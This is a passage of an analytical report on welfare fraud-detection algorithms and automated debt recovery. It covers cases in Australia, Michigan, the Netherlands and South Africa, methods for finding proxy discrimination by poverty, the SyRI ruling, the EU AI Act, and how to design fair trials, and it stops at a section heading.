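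The scheme ended in 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of the class action that followed. The government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged income. It had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in such debts from about 400,000 people, according to the law firm Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*. That is about A$4,250 each. Separately from the settlement, the government promised to refund about A$751 million. The judge also declared debts invalid where officials had relied solely on averaging, as summarised in Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation to resolve an appeal in the case.

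Robodebt calculated debts with a fixed rule that a spreadsheet could have applied, although it is often cited as a failure of artificial intelligence. The harm came from that rule, which contradicted the law, and from the policy of making recipients disprove the debts. A better risk score would have changed whom the department pursued, but the department would still have calculated false debts for them.

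Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations concern how the agency treats people after a mismatch. They include pausing debt recovery while someone disputes the debt, restoring a six-year limit on legal action to recover debts, and making it easier for people with "itinerant lifestyles" to deal with the agency. The commission also wanted staff to speak to recipients before removing vulnerability markers from their files.

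In *Chaplin*, an appeal to Australia's High Court, the judges have to decide how sure the government must be before it can recover an alleged debt, and what happens if nobody can now establish in which fortnight the person earned the money. The decision matters most to people who no longer have their records. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, describe it as the first social security case to reach that court in more than a decade.

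### Michigan: silence recorded as fraud

The US state of Michigan went further than Australia by using a computer system to accuse people of fraud. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, like Robodebt, could spread a person's earnings evenly across weeks, including those in which they had earned nothing.

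According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), when the system found a mismatch, it sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, including whether she had intentionally given false information, and allowed ten days for a reply. If she didn't reply, the system could issue a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. After a finding of fraud, the state demanded the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected some of the money from wages and tax refunds.

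A woman who missed a questionnaire about $1,000 of benefits could owe $5,000 before interest, even if the mismatch came only from averaging. By the time the state took money from her wages, she might also have missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

The state reviewed these findings after a legal challenge. An early review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that 93% were wrong, the figure most often quoted. A fuller review in 2017 covered 40,195 findings made entirely by the system and found that 85% were wrong. Both rates are for fraud accusations, so some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

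Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and the review found 44% of those fraud findings wrong, which is still a serious error rate. Human involvement probably reduced errors, although staff may also have handled different kinds of cases.

Fixed rules also caused the harm here. The worst rule treated a failure to answer as evidence of intent, even though a claimant might not answer because a letter was lost or an account was no longer used. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

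### The Dutch childcare scandal: a model and an all-or-nothing rule

Dutch parents can receive an allowance for part of their childcare costs and pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance and settles it later. For years, the authority reclaimed a full year's allowance if a parent could not show that she had paid her full share.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000 and the mother owes the remaining €2,000. She can prove that she paid €1,500. If the authority reduced the allowance in proportion to the share of the total cost that the missing €500 represents, she would repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000. The allowance was larger for parents on lower incomes, so the same missing receipt could leave a poorer family with a larger debt.

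Appeals did little to help, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019. The authority also denied normal repayment plans to parents it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed parliament, the government and the administrative courts. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

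From 2013 to 2019, the authority used a trained model to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of Dutch nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that staff did not know why the model had given an application a high score. A reviewer who does not know the reason cannot check whether it was sensible, and may search the whole file for something wrong.

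It is much less certain how many of the ruined families the model selected. The authority also investigated whole childminding agencies that it suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to their customers without examining each parent's conduct. In one investigation that began in 2014, about 300 families were flagged for their choice of childminder and lost their allowances.

The model's discriminatory selection was harmful in itself, and it exposed more people to the recovery rule. But the rule could ruin a family no matter how the authority had selected that family. Even with a fair model, the rule would still have turned €500 shortfalls into €10,000 debts, though the debts would have been spread more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents.

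### South Africa: every deposit counted as income

In South Africa, the harm was that people were refused a benefit. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and asks banks how much money has entered the applicants' accounts. Under the rules challenged in court, an applicant whose deposits exceeded R624 in a month did not qualify.

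Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy school shoes for his children. The check on her bank account counts the money as her income, and she loses that month's grant. If she passes the money to a cousin who does the shopping, the same R700 can disqualify the cousin too.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a High Court of South Africa judge found this check unfair and unreasonable because it ignored why someone had received the money. Some applicants shared an account with relatives or had no account. The government databases were out of date, so applicants could fail because an old entry listed them as students or as receiving unemployment insurance. The judge called it "absurd" to expect poor applicants to keep the government's own records current.

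The appeal process could not correct these mistakes, because applicants were not allowed to submit new evidence. The woman could not send a message from her brother explaining the payment, so whoever decided her appeal would see the same R700. The state conceded in court that this process was too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the campaigners who brought the case, 99% of appeals fail and a third of database checks are wrong. The high failure rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were sound, because the appeal repeats the original check.

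Estimates of wrongful refusals are rough. The campaigners relied on a 2021 research report which suggested that 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, were refused. The researchers inferred this from how quickly people move in and out of work and from the age of the data, which was over one to two years old. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect, but this fall does not measure errors in the checks because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at that time.

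The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income for a grant of this size, and the judge accepted that there was a "huge risk of abuse". He let the agency keep asking applicants about gifts and other money they had received, but he rejected counting all of it. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. He struck down the database and bank checks, the ban on new evidence and the rule that people could apply only online.

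These definitions do more than correct errors. Under the ruling, a man whose sister voluntarily sends him R1,000 every month would count as having no income, even though he can spend the money. The government may reasonably object to that. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's warning that the changes ordered by the High Court could cost up to R139 billion a year. That figure also reflects how many more people would qualify.

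The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled three months later, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

The case sometimes comes up in debates about AI, as in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). But the checks described in the judgment only add up deposits and compare the total with R624, which doesn't require a trained model. The judge concluded that the government kept using these checks to reduce the number of people it had to pay. The government is contesting that finding. If the finding is right, the mistakes were useful to the government, which would not have wanted more accurate software.

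### Do people correct wrong scores?

Agencies often respond to criticism of a risk model by saying that a person makes the final decision. The best evidence on how people use risk scores in such decisions comes from American child welfare, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Teams of caseworkers discussed each report, and some teams then looked at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

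The caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgement. When a score differed, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's history. Only two decisions changed because of a score, both from no action to further investigation. Decisions had no statistically significant association with scores.

This is some evidence that staff do not simply obey the computer. It does not show that they were right to disagree, because the researchers did not measure which judgement was more accurate. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the study covers a single county soon after the tool was introduced.

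Larger experiments found that scores can improve decisions. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where chance determined whether supervisors saw a score. Supervisors who saw one arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities. *Better Together?* (2025), an experiment with 4,681 families, found that access to a score improved outcomes for children. Rittenhouse (2026) found that a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home.

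In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could do this because they had information the model lacked, including what the caller had just told them. Reviewers also differ from one another. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior colleagues to send a report for investigation when looking at similar cases with the same score.

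Wrong flags are probably harder to correct in benefit checks than in these cases. Nobody has reported most of the claimants a model selects, so the investigator may have no separate account of the suspected problem. The Colorado teams formed a view before they saw the score, whereas a benefit investigator often opens a file because of a score. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that fraud examiners may rely too much on a score or look for familiar patterns. An investigator who expects to find undeclared income may mistake a transfer from a claimant's sister for wages.

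French investigators do not treat a high score as proof. Most checks prompted by CAF's model lead to no repayment, and staff skip many high scorers. They may still misjudge the remaining cases, and some of the questions they face have no clear answer. The sociologist Vincent Dubois observed French home investigators before CAF introduced its national models. In *Le paradoxe du contrôleur* (2009), he describes how they had to apply vague legal categories, such as living as a couple, using what they saw in the home and what the claimant told them. If a woman shares a friend's flat because she cannot afford her own, whether she is treated as part of a couple may depend on how one investigator interprets two names on the letterbox.

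## Finding the error on paper, before any claimant is scored

Before a risk model affects anyone, the agency building it has a list of variables, training data and a draft of the model. It can use these to check whether each variable has a plausible link to overpayments, how closely the variables follow deprivation, and how a score responds when an entry changes. These checks take little effort and could raise early doubts about using address changes. They work less well for poverty than for sex or age, partly because benefit files seldom record who is deprived. The usual measures of how closely a variable follows deprivation can also be low for a variable that sends mostly poor people to investigators.

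### What links the variable to an overpayment?

For each variable, a reviewer can write down which benefit rule could turn that circumstance into a wrong payment. A change of address can cause one because housing support depends on rent. But the error comes from an out-of-date file, and some variables indicate that much better than the number of moves.

| Possible variable | Link to an overpayment | Who else it would pick out |
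|---|---|---|
| Number of addresses in two years | Weak, because each reported move gave the agency a chance to correct the payment | People who lost a home, young private tenants |
| New address but the same rent on file | Strong, because two homes rarely cost exactly the same | People whose caseworker has not finished the update |
| Returned letters | Moderate, because they can reveal an unreported move | People in hostels and shared homes |

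The reviewer should also write down whether she expects a variable to raise or lower the risk score before she sees the model's weights, since people can explain almost any result afterwards. The French model of 2018, for example, gave recent movers a slightly lower weight than settled claimants. If a draft model does the same when she expected recent moves to raise the risk, the variable is not working in the way that justified including it.

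*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that Rotterdam could have found its model's biases by reading the list of variables. The paper compares the 315 variables, which a city alderman published in a letter in 2021, with the history of Dutch welfare policy. They included a mother's age when she first gave birth, her number of children, the length of her relationship and the time since the city had required her to learn Dutch. The paper finds almost no variables with a direct causal link to fraud, and notes that the list left out how much benefit the claimant received and whether they met the conditions for it. Several variables recorded good reasons for not working, such as illness.

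The analysis is convincing in its main point but overstates it in places. Dutch benefits are lower for people who share a home with other adults, so variables about partners do have some connection to a rule. Its importance figures come from the trained model and show how much a variable influenced scores but not in which direction, so a medical exemption might have lowered some scores. The analysis also came after journalists had identified the groups with high scores. A reviewer in 2017 would have faced 315 variables without that guidance, and might have looked for signs of migration and missed signs of poverty.

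Van Schie and colleagues also describe a Dutch crime prediction system whose developers removed one variable, the share of residents with a non-Western migration background, before the national launch in 2017. But the system still learned from past police reports, which are selective, and reviewing the variables does not correct that selectivity.

The Rotterdam controversy led to an advisory report by El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. Leiden University (2023) describes it as a set of concrete norms for avoiding unfair treatment when cities re-examine benefit claims. Written norms are a firmer basis for review than a reviewer's own judgement. But they don't solve the problem CAF had with its rule on sensitive variables, because nearly every sign of low income is relevant to some means-tested rule.

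### Association and influence

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines *proxy use* as occurring when some part of a model's calculation is strongly associated with a protected characteristic and also influences the result. Both conditions are needed because a variable can be closely related to deprivation without affecting the score, or have a large effect on the score without being related to deprivation.

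Three hypothetical banks know their applicants' postcodes but not their race. The first lends only in mostly white areas, so it uses postcode as a proxy for race. The second lends in a mixture of areas unrelated to race, so it does not use postcode as a proxy, even though it could work out many applicants' race from their postcodes. The third favours white areas but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably refuse. It still sorts people by race, but its approval rates look equal, so a test of those rates alone would clear it. Only someone who can inspect the calculation would find the proxy.

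Datta and colleagues measure association with *normalised mutual information*, which expresses how much two variables reveal about each other:

association = 1 − [H(X given Z) + H(Z given X)] ÷ H(X and Z together)

Here X is the suspected proxy, Z is the protected characteristic and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the variables are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. The formula works in both directions because an analyst with enough variables can predict almost any characteristic, so a one-way test would flag most models.

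The program measures a suspected proxy's influence by replacing one person's value for it with that of another person chosen at random, and recording how often the decision changes. It repeats this for every part of the model, because the proxy may be a combination of variables. A human reviewer then decides whether each proxy is acceptable.

In one test, Datta and colleagues removed sex from census data on about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict high incomes. The tree first split people by relationship status, which includes the categories "husband" and "wife". In a small Japanese credit dataset, the first split was by whether the applicant had a job. Job status was more closely associated with sex than the whole model was (0.020 against 0.005), but a lender could defend using it as relevant to repayment. Their program can also repair a model by replacing part of it with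 a constant, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The method is limited for benefits because it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect, and because it needs test data that record the protected characteristic.

### A small reading for a large disparity

The earlier example of 10,000 households shows how these measures can mislead. The agency flagged every household that had moved three or more times in two years. These were 200 of the 2,000 deprived households and 80 of the 8,000 others.

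The entropy is 0.184 bits for frequent moving, 0.722 bits for deprivation and 0.880 bits for the two together. Once deprivation is known, 0.880 − 0.722 = 0.158 bits of uncertainty remain about moving. Once moving is known, 0.880 − 0.184 = 0.696 bits remain about deprivation. The association is therefore 1 − (0.158 + 0.696) ÷ 0.880, or about 0.03.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.03 |
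| Squared correlation | 0.048 |
| Influence (chance that a random swap changes the flag) | 0.05 |
| Deprived share of flagged households | 71% |
| Deprived households' chance of a flag, compared with others | 10 times |

The top three results look harmlessly small on a scale from 0 to 1 because they average over the whole caseload, and 97% of households did not move often. Knowing that a household is in that group reveals little about whether it is deprived, since 18.5% of the group is deprived, compared with 20% of the caseload. But the agency acts only on the other 3%. The number of moves alone decides who gets a flag, yet its influence is also low because two households picked at random will usually both be unflagged when a system flags few people.

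A plain table of counts is more useful here, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) found with the same kind of census data in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. Relationship status and sex had a mutual information of only 0.271, although 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were men. Weerts and colleagues also warn against trusting tiny groups. All 23 people born in Laos were in the same racial category, but that is too few to establish a general link. A newer framework, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), is designed to apply one consistent criterion to proxies however rare the group is.

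### When variables combine

The search is faster for models that add up weighted variables. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) examine *components*, which are parts of the weighted sum and can include just part of a variable's weight. They measure a component's association with the protected characteristic by the squared correlation between the two, and its influence by its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. In the earlier example, where a recent move added 10 points and an interrupted benefit added 5, the move's points have a variance of 16 and the whole score has a variance of 28, so the move's influence is 0.57.

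The search took less than a second in Yeom and colleagues' tests. An agency that uses a logistic regression, such as CAF, could run the search on the sum of the weights before converting that sum to a score. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. Frequent moving, at 0.048 in the example, would not be flagged even at that strict limit.

A combination of variables can be a stronger proxy than any single one. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which directly measured race. The strongest association between a single variable and the communities' racial make-up was 0.73, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85. The model's predictions were also more closely associated with racial make-up (0.65) than the actual crime rates were (0.48).

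Another component had 14.5 times the variance of the entire score, which is possible because other variables cancelled most of its effect. Similarly, a benefit model could add points for a recent move and subtract most of them for living with relatives. A reviewer who looked only at final scores would not see either effect, and deleting the variable for living with relatives could leave the points for a recent move with nothing to offset them.

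Yeom and colleagues also let the reviewer exempt one variable whose use she considers justified. The program then looks for proxies that this variable cannot account for. They tested this on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that predicted who would be involved in a shooting. They did not have the model itself, so they built an approximation from 290,085 people's records. The approximation contained only weak proxies for race, and exempting gang membership removed the strongest of them.

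Exempting the wrong variable can hide bias. If police record gang membership more readily for Black men, for example, exempting gang membership hides that bias. In a benefit model, the obvious variable to exempt is income or the amount of benefit, because the agency cannot calculate an entitlement without it. But that variable could account for most of the model's link with deprivation, so exempting it could leave little for the reviewer to find.

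To measure combinations in more complicated models, Weerts and colleagues suggest trying to predict the protected characteristic from all the other variables. The analyst should use the same kind of model as the agency, since 500 decision trees can pick up patterns that a simple correlation misses. For deprivation, she could ask a sample of claimants whether they are behind on rent or going without heating, then test how well their files predict the answers. At the rate in the example, a random sample of 2,000 would include only about 56 frequent movers, so she should include more of them.

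An index of neighbourhood deprivation is cheaper but less precise, because it gives everyone in an area the same value. The woman who lost her flat would count as financially comfortable if her sister lived in a prosperous district.

### A proposed legal limit on proxies

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes a legal test for American cases. If two models do a legitimate job equally well, an organisation should use the one with less total *proxy power*, the extent to which its variables indirectly bring in a protected characteristic. Where models are too close to compare reliably, lawmakers could set a cap, and Fagan uses 5% as an illustration.

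Fagan's general rule would suit a benefit agency well. The agency could draft one model with address history and one without, and drop the address history if both found the same number of overpayments. The rule is less clear when dropping a variable makes the model somewhat less accurate, which is harder and probably more common.

One of Fagan's suggested measurements has a serious flaw. The analyst first calculates R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains, and then adds race to the model. If R² rises from 65% to 70%, Fagan takes the model's proxy power to be 5%. But that increase comes from information about race that the model lacked. If the model already contained a perfect proxy for race, adding race would not raise R², so the measured proxy power would be zero.

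In Fagan's own example, a bank predicts loan defaults perfectly from changed surnames and joint accounts, both proxies for divorce. Adding marital status cannot raise R² above 100%, so the bank would pass a test that looks for an increase. Fagan also describes a measure that multiplies each variable's correlation with the protected characteristic by its importance in the model and adds up the results. This measure at least rises when proxies become stronger, though Fagan acknowledges it can be inaccurate.

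In the divorce example, surnames and joint accounts lose all their predictive power when Fagan adds marital status to the bank's model. An agency that had surveyed claimants about deprivation could run the same test by adding their answers to its draft model. If the weight on moving house then falls to nearly zero, moves were predicting overpayments mainly because poor people move more. If it barely changes, moving probably carries some risk of its own or is a proxy for something else, such as youth.

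### Changing one entry and rescoring

A tester with access to the draft model can change one entry in a file and rescore the file, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. Weerts and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward for a single variable. The tester can repeat the test for many claimants, plot the score against every possible value of that entry, and count how many people cross the threshold for a check. The count matters because a small change in score can affect many people if their scores are close to the threshold.

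The method shows only how the model responds to that entry, which can be badly misleading when a real event changes several entries at once. In the earlier calculation with the French model of 2018, the new date alone lowered the woman's score, but changing all the entries linked to her move raised it. A tester who changed only the date would have reported that moving house slightly helps a claimant.

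Weerts and colleagues describe a similar case in hiring. A model gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject, so changing only the subject on a CV has little effect on the score. But computer science students start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied a different subject would also have had different experience, and therefore a different score.

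Changing one entry can also produce a file for a person who could not exist. Someone who moved three times in the past year cannot have lived at their current address for ten years. The training data contains no such case, and in a model made of decision trees the score may depend on an arbitrary branch.

The tester can instead change linked entries together, but then she has to decide which ones belong to a move and how often they accompany it. If only one move in twenty leads to a returned letter, adding one every time exaggerates the effect. She could also compare real files from just before and six months after a move. Those files contain realistic combinations, but some people will have lost a job in the same period, which also affects the score. Changing only the address avoids that problem but leaves out the move's other consequences, so it is worth doing both, though neither test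 establishes whether a higher score is deserved.

### Why fairness tests leave poverty out

Standard fairness tests compare groups, so the tester needs to know who belongs to each group. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) includes a theorem that if the background information does not mention the protected variable, no other variable counts as a proxy for it. An agency that has recorded nothing about deprivation will therefore find no proxies for deprivation, whatever its model does.

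Auditors can lack data on other characteristics too, because privacy law may prevent them from obtaining it. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used a tool that searches for unfairly treated groups without auditors having to specify the groups in advance. A similar tool might find that people with several recent addresses have unusually high scores, but someone would still have to recognise those people as poor.

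The other reason is legal. Developers usually test for the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and the law on poverty differs widely.

| | Is poverty a protected ground? |
|---|---|
| France | Yes. Since 2016 the law has covered particular vulnerability caused by a person's economic situation, if it is apparent or known to whoever discriminates. |
| European Union | Not in the equality directives. The Charter of Fundamental Rights lists social origin and property, but binds member states only when they implement EU law. |
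| United Kingdom | Not among the nine characteristics in the Equality Act 2010. |
| South Africa | Not listed in the constitution. The Equality Act of 2000 lets courts recognise further grounds and names socio-economic status as one to consider. |

South Africa's Equality Court in Cape Town used this flexibility in 2018, when it found that the way police allocated officers discriminated unfairly on the grounds of race and poverty. British claimants usually have to show that a model disadvantages a group the Equality Act does protect, such as women or disabled people. They can also turn to human rights law, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of "other status". The House of Lords accepted in 2008 that homelessness could be such a status, but still upheld a rule that denied a homeless man a disability supplement. Scotland and Wales require some of their public bodies to consider socio-economic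 disadvantage in strategic decisions, but this duty does not cover DWP.

Even where the law protects poor people, the link between poverty and moving may be too loose to support a claim of direct discrimination, which an agency generally cannot justify. Weerts and colleagues explain that British courts require an exact match, meaning that everyone a criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In the leading case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only men could be disadvantaged by the difference. The EU's Court of Justice is somewhat less strict, but it also looks for an inseparable connection.

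Many people who move house are not poor, so a count of addresses would fail the British test. Receipt of a minimum-income benefit comes much closer to passing, because the agency pays it only to people with low incomes. Under a law like France's, campaigners might therefore have a stronger claim of direct discrimination over benefit receipt than over addresses, where they would probably have to argue indirect discrimination.

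### SyRI and the cost of secrecy

Outsiders can run these checks only if they can see the design. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its model, code and training data. The main European ruling on a benefit system that nobody outside government could check concerns SyRI (System Risk Indication). Dutch public bodies used SyRI to combine their records and pick out people for investigation.

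*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how SyRI worked. Agencies supplied data from up to 17 broad categories to a central bureau, which replaced names with codes and compared the records with a list of risk indicators. The bureau then restored the names in suspicious cases and sent them to the welfare ministry for further analysis. The government kept the actual indicators, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, telling parliament that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection.

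It did publish a few examples of possible indicators. One was that two people live together but report different addresses, which matters because a couple living apart can claim more. This indicator has a benefit rule behind it, and it uses addresses far more specifically than a count of moves does. The court could not tell whether the other indicators were equally sound.

Civil liberties groups and a trade union challenged the system, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled for them on 5 February. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But they found the law behind SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", according to the Dutch judiciary's summary (Rechtspraak, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The law did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as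 a higher risk. The state also had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them as a risk. The court concluded that the law violated the right to private life.

The court saw a risk that SyRI might unintentionally make connections based on "a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background", and noted that the state had used it only in so-called problem districts. Because the indicators were secret, the court could not establish whether SyRI had discriminated. It did not need to establish this, because the state had failed to show that its safeguards were adequate.

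Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the judgment will have limited immediate effects because it comes from a lower court and depends on the circumstances of one system. It does not prohibit risk scoring or require agencies to publish every weight. An agency worried that fraudsters might exploit the details could give the full model to an independent reviewer in confidence and publish only the variables and the reason for each. But the judgment makes it harder for a government to claim that the intrusion is necessary while keeping everything secret.

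### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will make some of these checks compulsory. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Developers will have to document the system's design, manage its risks and examine the training data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. Before first using the system, public bodies will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, identify the groups it is likely to affect, and arrange human oversight.

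Developers may well look for proxies as part of this work. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which discusses data bias under the act, notes that policymakers may expect them to identify and remove strong proxies. But the equality directives do not cover poverty, which again weakens the protection for claimants. An agency could test its data for bias by sex and ethnicity and consider that enough. The duty to identify affected groups is broader, so it gives campaigners a better basis for demanding a test for bias by deprivation.

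It is also unclear which benefit models the act covers. An agency could argue that a model that only selects files for checking does not assess or reclaim anything, or that a short formula is not AI. The Dutch Algorithm Register labels Rotterdam's old model a "High-Risk AI-system", which suggests that at least some officials read the category broadly. The entry's impact assessment field is blank.

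These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefit systems and the later one to AI built into regulated products. The 2024 text gave public authorities longer, until August 2030, to bring systems already in use into line. CAF introduced its current model in January 2026, so even if the act covers it, CAF may not have to comply until August 2030 unless it significantly changes the design.

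## Testing on real cases before full use

Checks on paper can show that a model scores frequent movers higher, but not whether they have more overpayments. To find out, an agency can score a random sample of claims, hide the scores from investigators and have them investigate every claim in the sample. Amsterdam tried something close to this with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and abandoned it in 2023 after a live pilot. In the UK, DWP has fully measured the fairness of its advances model for only one characteristic, age.

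### How to run the trial

1. The agency draws claims by lot, taking extra from any small group it wants to compare.
2. The model scores each claim from the file as it stands that day. The agency stores the scores where investigators cannot see them.
3. Investigators check every claim by the same procedure.
4. Analysts apply the planned threshold to the stored scores and list the claims the model would have flagged.
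5. They compare the results for deprived and other claimants, and for people who have moved often and people who have not.

Investigators have to check everyone, including claimants the model did not flag, because otherwise nobody knows how many overpayments the model missed or how many correctly paid claimants it left alone. They have to use the same procedure for each person because a home visit can uncover things that a phone call does not. Hiding the scores stops investigators from looking harder at the people the model ranked highest.

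Unanswered letters should be recorded separately from errors. Suppose 20% of claimants are overpaid, whether or not they move often, but 30% of frequent movers and 10% of others never see the letter. If the agency records silence as an error, it will measure error rates of 44% for frequent movers and 28% for others, which would seem to confirm that moving often is a warning sign.

The checks affect claimants, even though the hidden scores do not. In a sample of 2,000 claims with an overpayment rate of 18%, about 1,640 people would undergo a check that finds nothing to recover. An agency can avoid most of this burden by using random audits it already carries out, such as CAF's or the yearly sample from which DWP estimates fraud and error. If the model was trained on those audits, analysts need to test it on files left out of training, because models usually appear more accurate on the cases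 used to train them.

A trial that hides scores from staff cannot show how staff react to them. Testing this requires a second stage, in which staff see the scores for a random half of the flagged claims and handle the other half without them.

### Measures that can disagree

Analysts can count a model's flags in several ways:

- The *flag rate* is the share of a group that the model flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of a group's correctly paid claimants that the model flags.
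- The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged claimants who turn out to be correctly paid.
- The *false positive share* is the number of wrongly flagged claimants divided by everyone in the group, including those with overpayments.
- The *fraud yield* is the share of flagged claimants whom investigators confirm as having committed fraud.

These can point in opposite directions. In the earlier example of equal fraud and unequal error, 6% of settled claimants and 21% of unsettled ones had been overpaid, and 1% of each group had committed fraud. Suppose a model flags 60% of the overpayments in each group, including 60% of the frauds. It also flags 10% of the correctly paid claimants in each group.

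| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 36 of 60 | 126 of 210 |
| Correctly paid and flagged | 94 of 940 | 79 of 790 |
| Flag rate | 13.0% | 20.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 72% | 39% |
| False positive share | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Fraud yield | 4.6% | 2.9% |

The agency and advocates for each group of claimants could cite different figures, all of them correct. The agency could cite the equal false positive rates as proof of fairness. An advocate for unsettled claimants could cite the flag rates, and an advocate for settled claimants could cite the false discovery rates, since most flags on settled claimants are wrong.

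The conflict comes from the different overpayment rates. If p is the share of a group with an overpayment, then:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate) × share of overpayments flagged

The first term, p ÷ (1 − p), is 0.064 for the settled group and 0.266 for the unsettled group. If the agency required flags to be equally reliable in both groups and the model to catch the same share of overpayments in each, the model would have to flag correctly paid unsettled claimants 4.2 times as often as correctly paid settled ones.

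When groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model cannot make all the measures of bias equal across them, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. A perfect model would have no false positives in either group, though its flag rates would still differ. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* therefore goes too far in calling it mathematically guaranteed that reducing one kind of bias will increase another when true rates differ.

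The false positive rate depends on what the agency says it is looking for. In the table, only correctly paid claimants count as false positives. If the agency treats its flags as suspected fraud, claimants with honest errors should count too. The rate then becomes 12.5% for settled claimants and 20.1% for unsettled ones, so the two groups no longer appear equal. A trial should report the rate under both definitions.

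The fraud yield also depends on how fraud is defined. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, explains that Dutch social security treats every breach of the duty to report information as fraud. The city said it would distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and mistakes. Without that distinction, a trial's count of confirmed fraud could consist largely of honest errors.

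### How many claimants are enough

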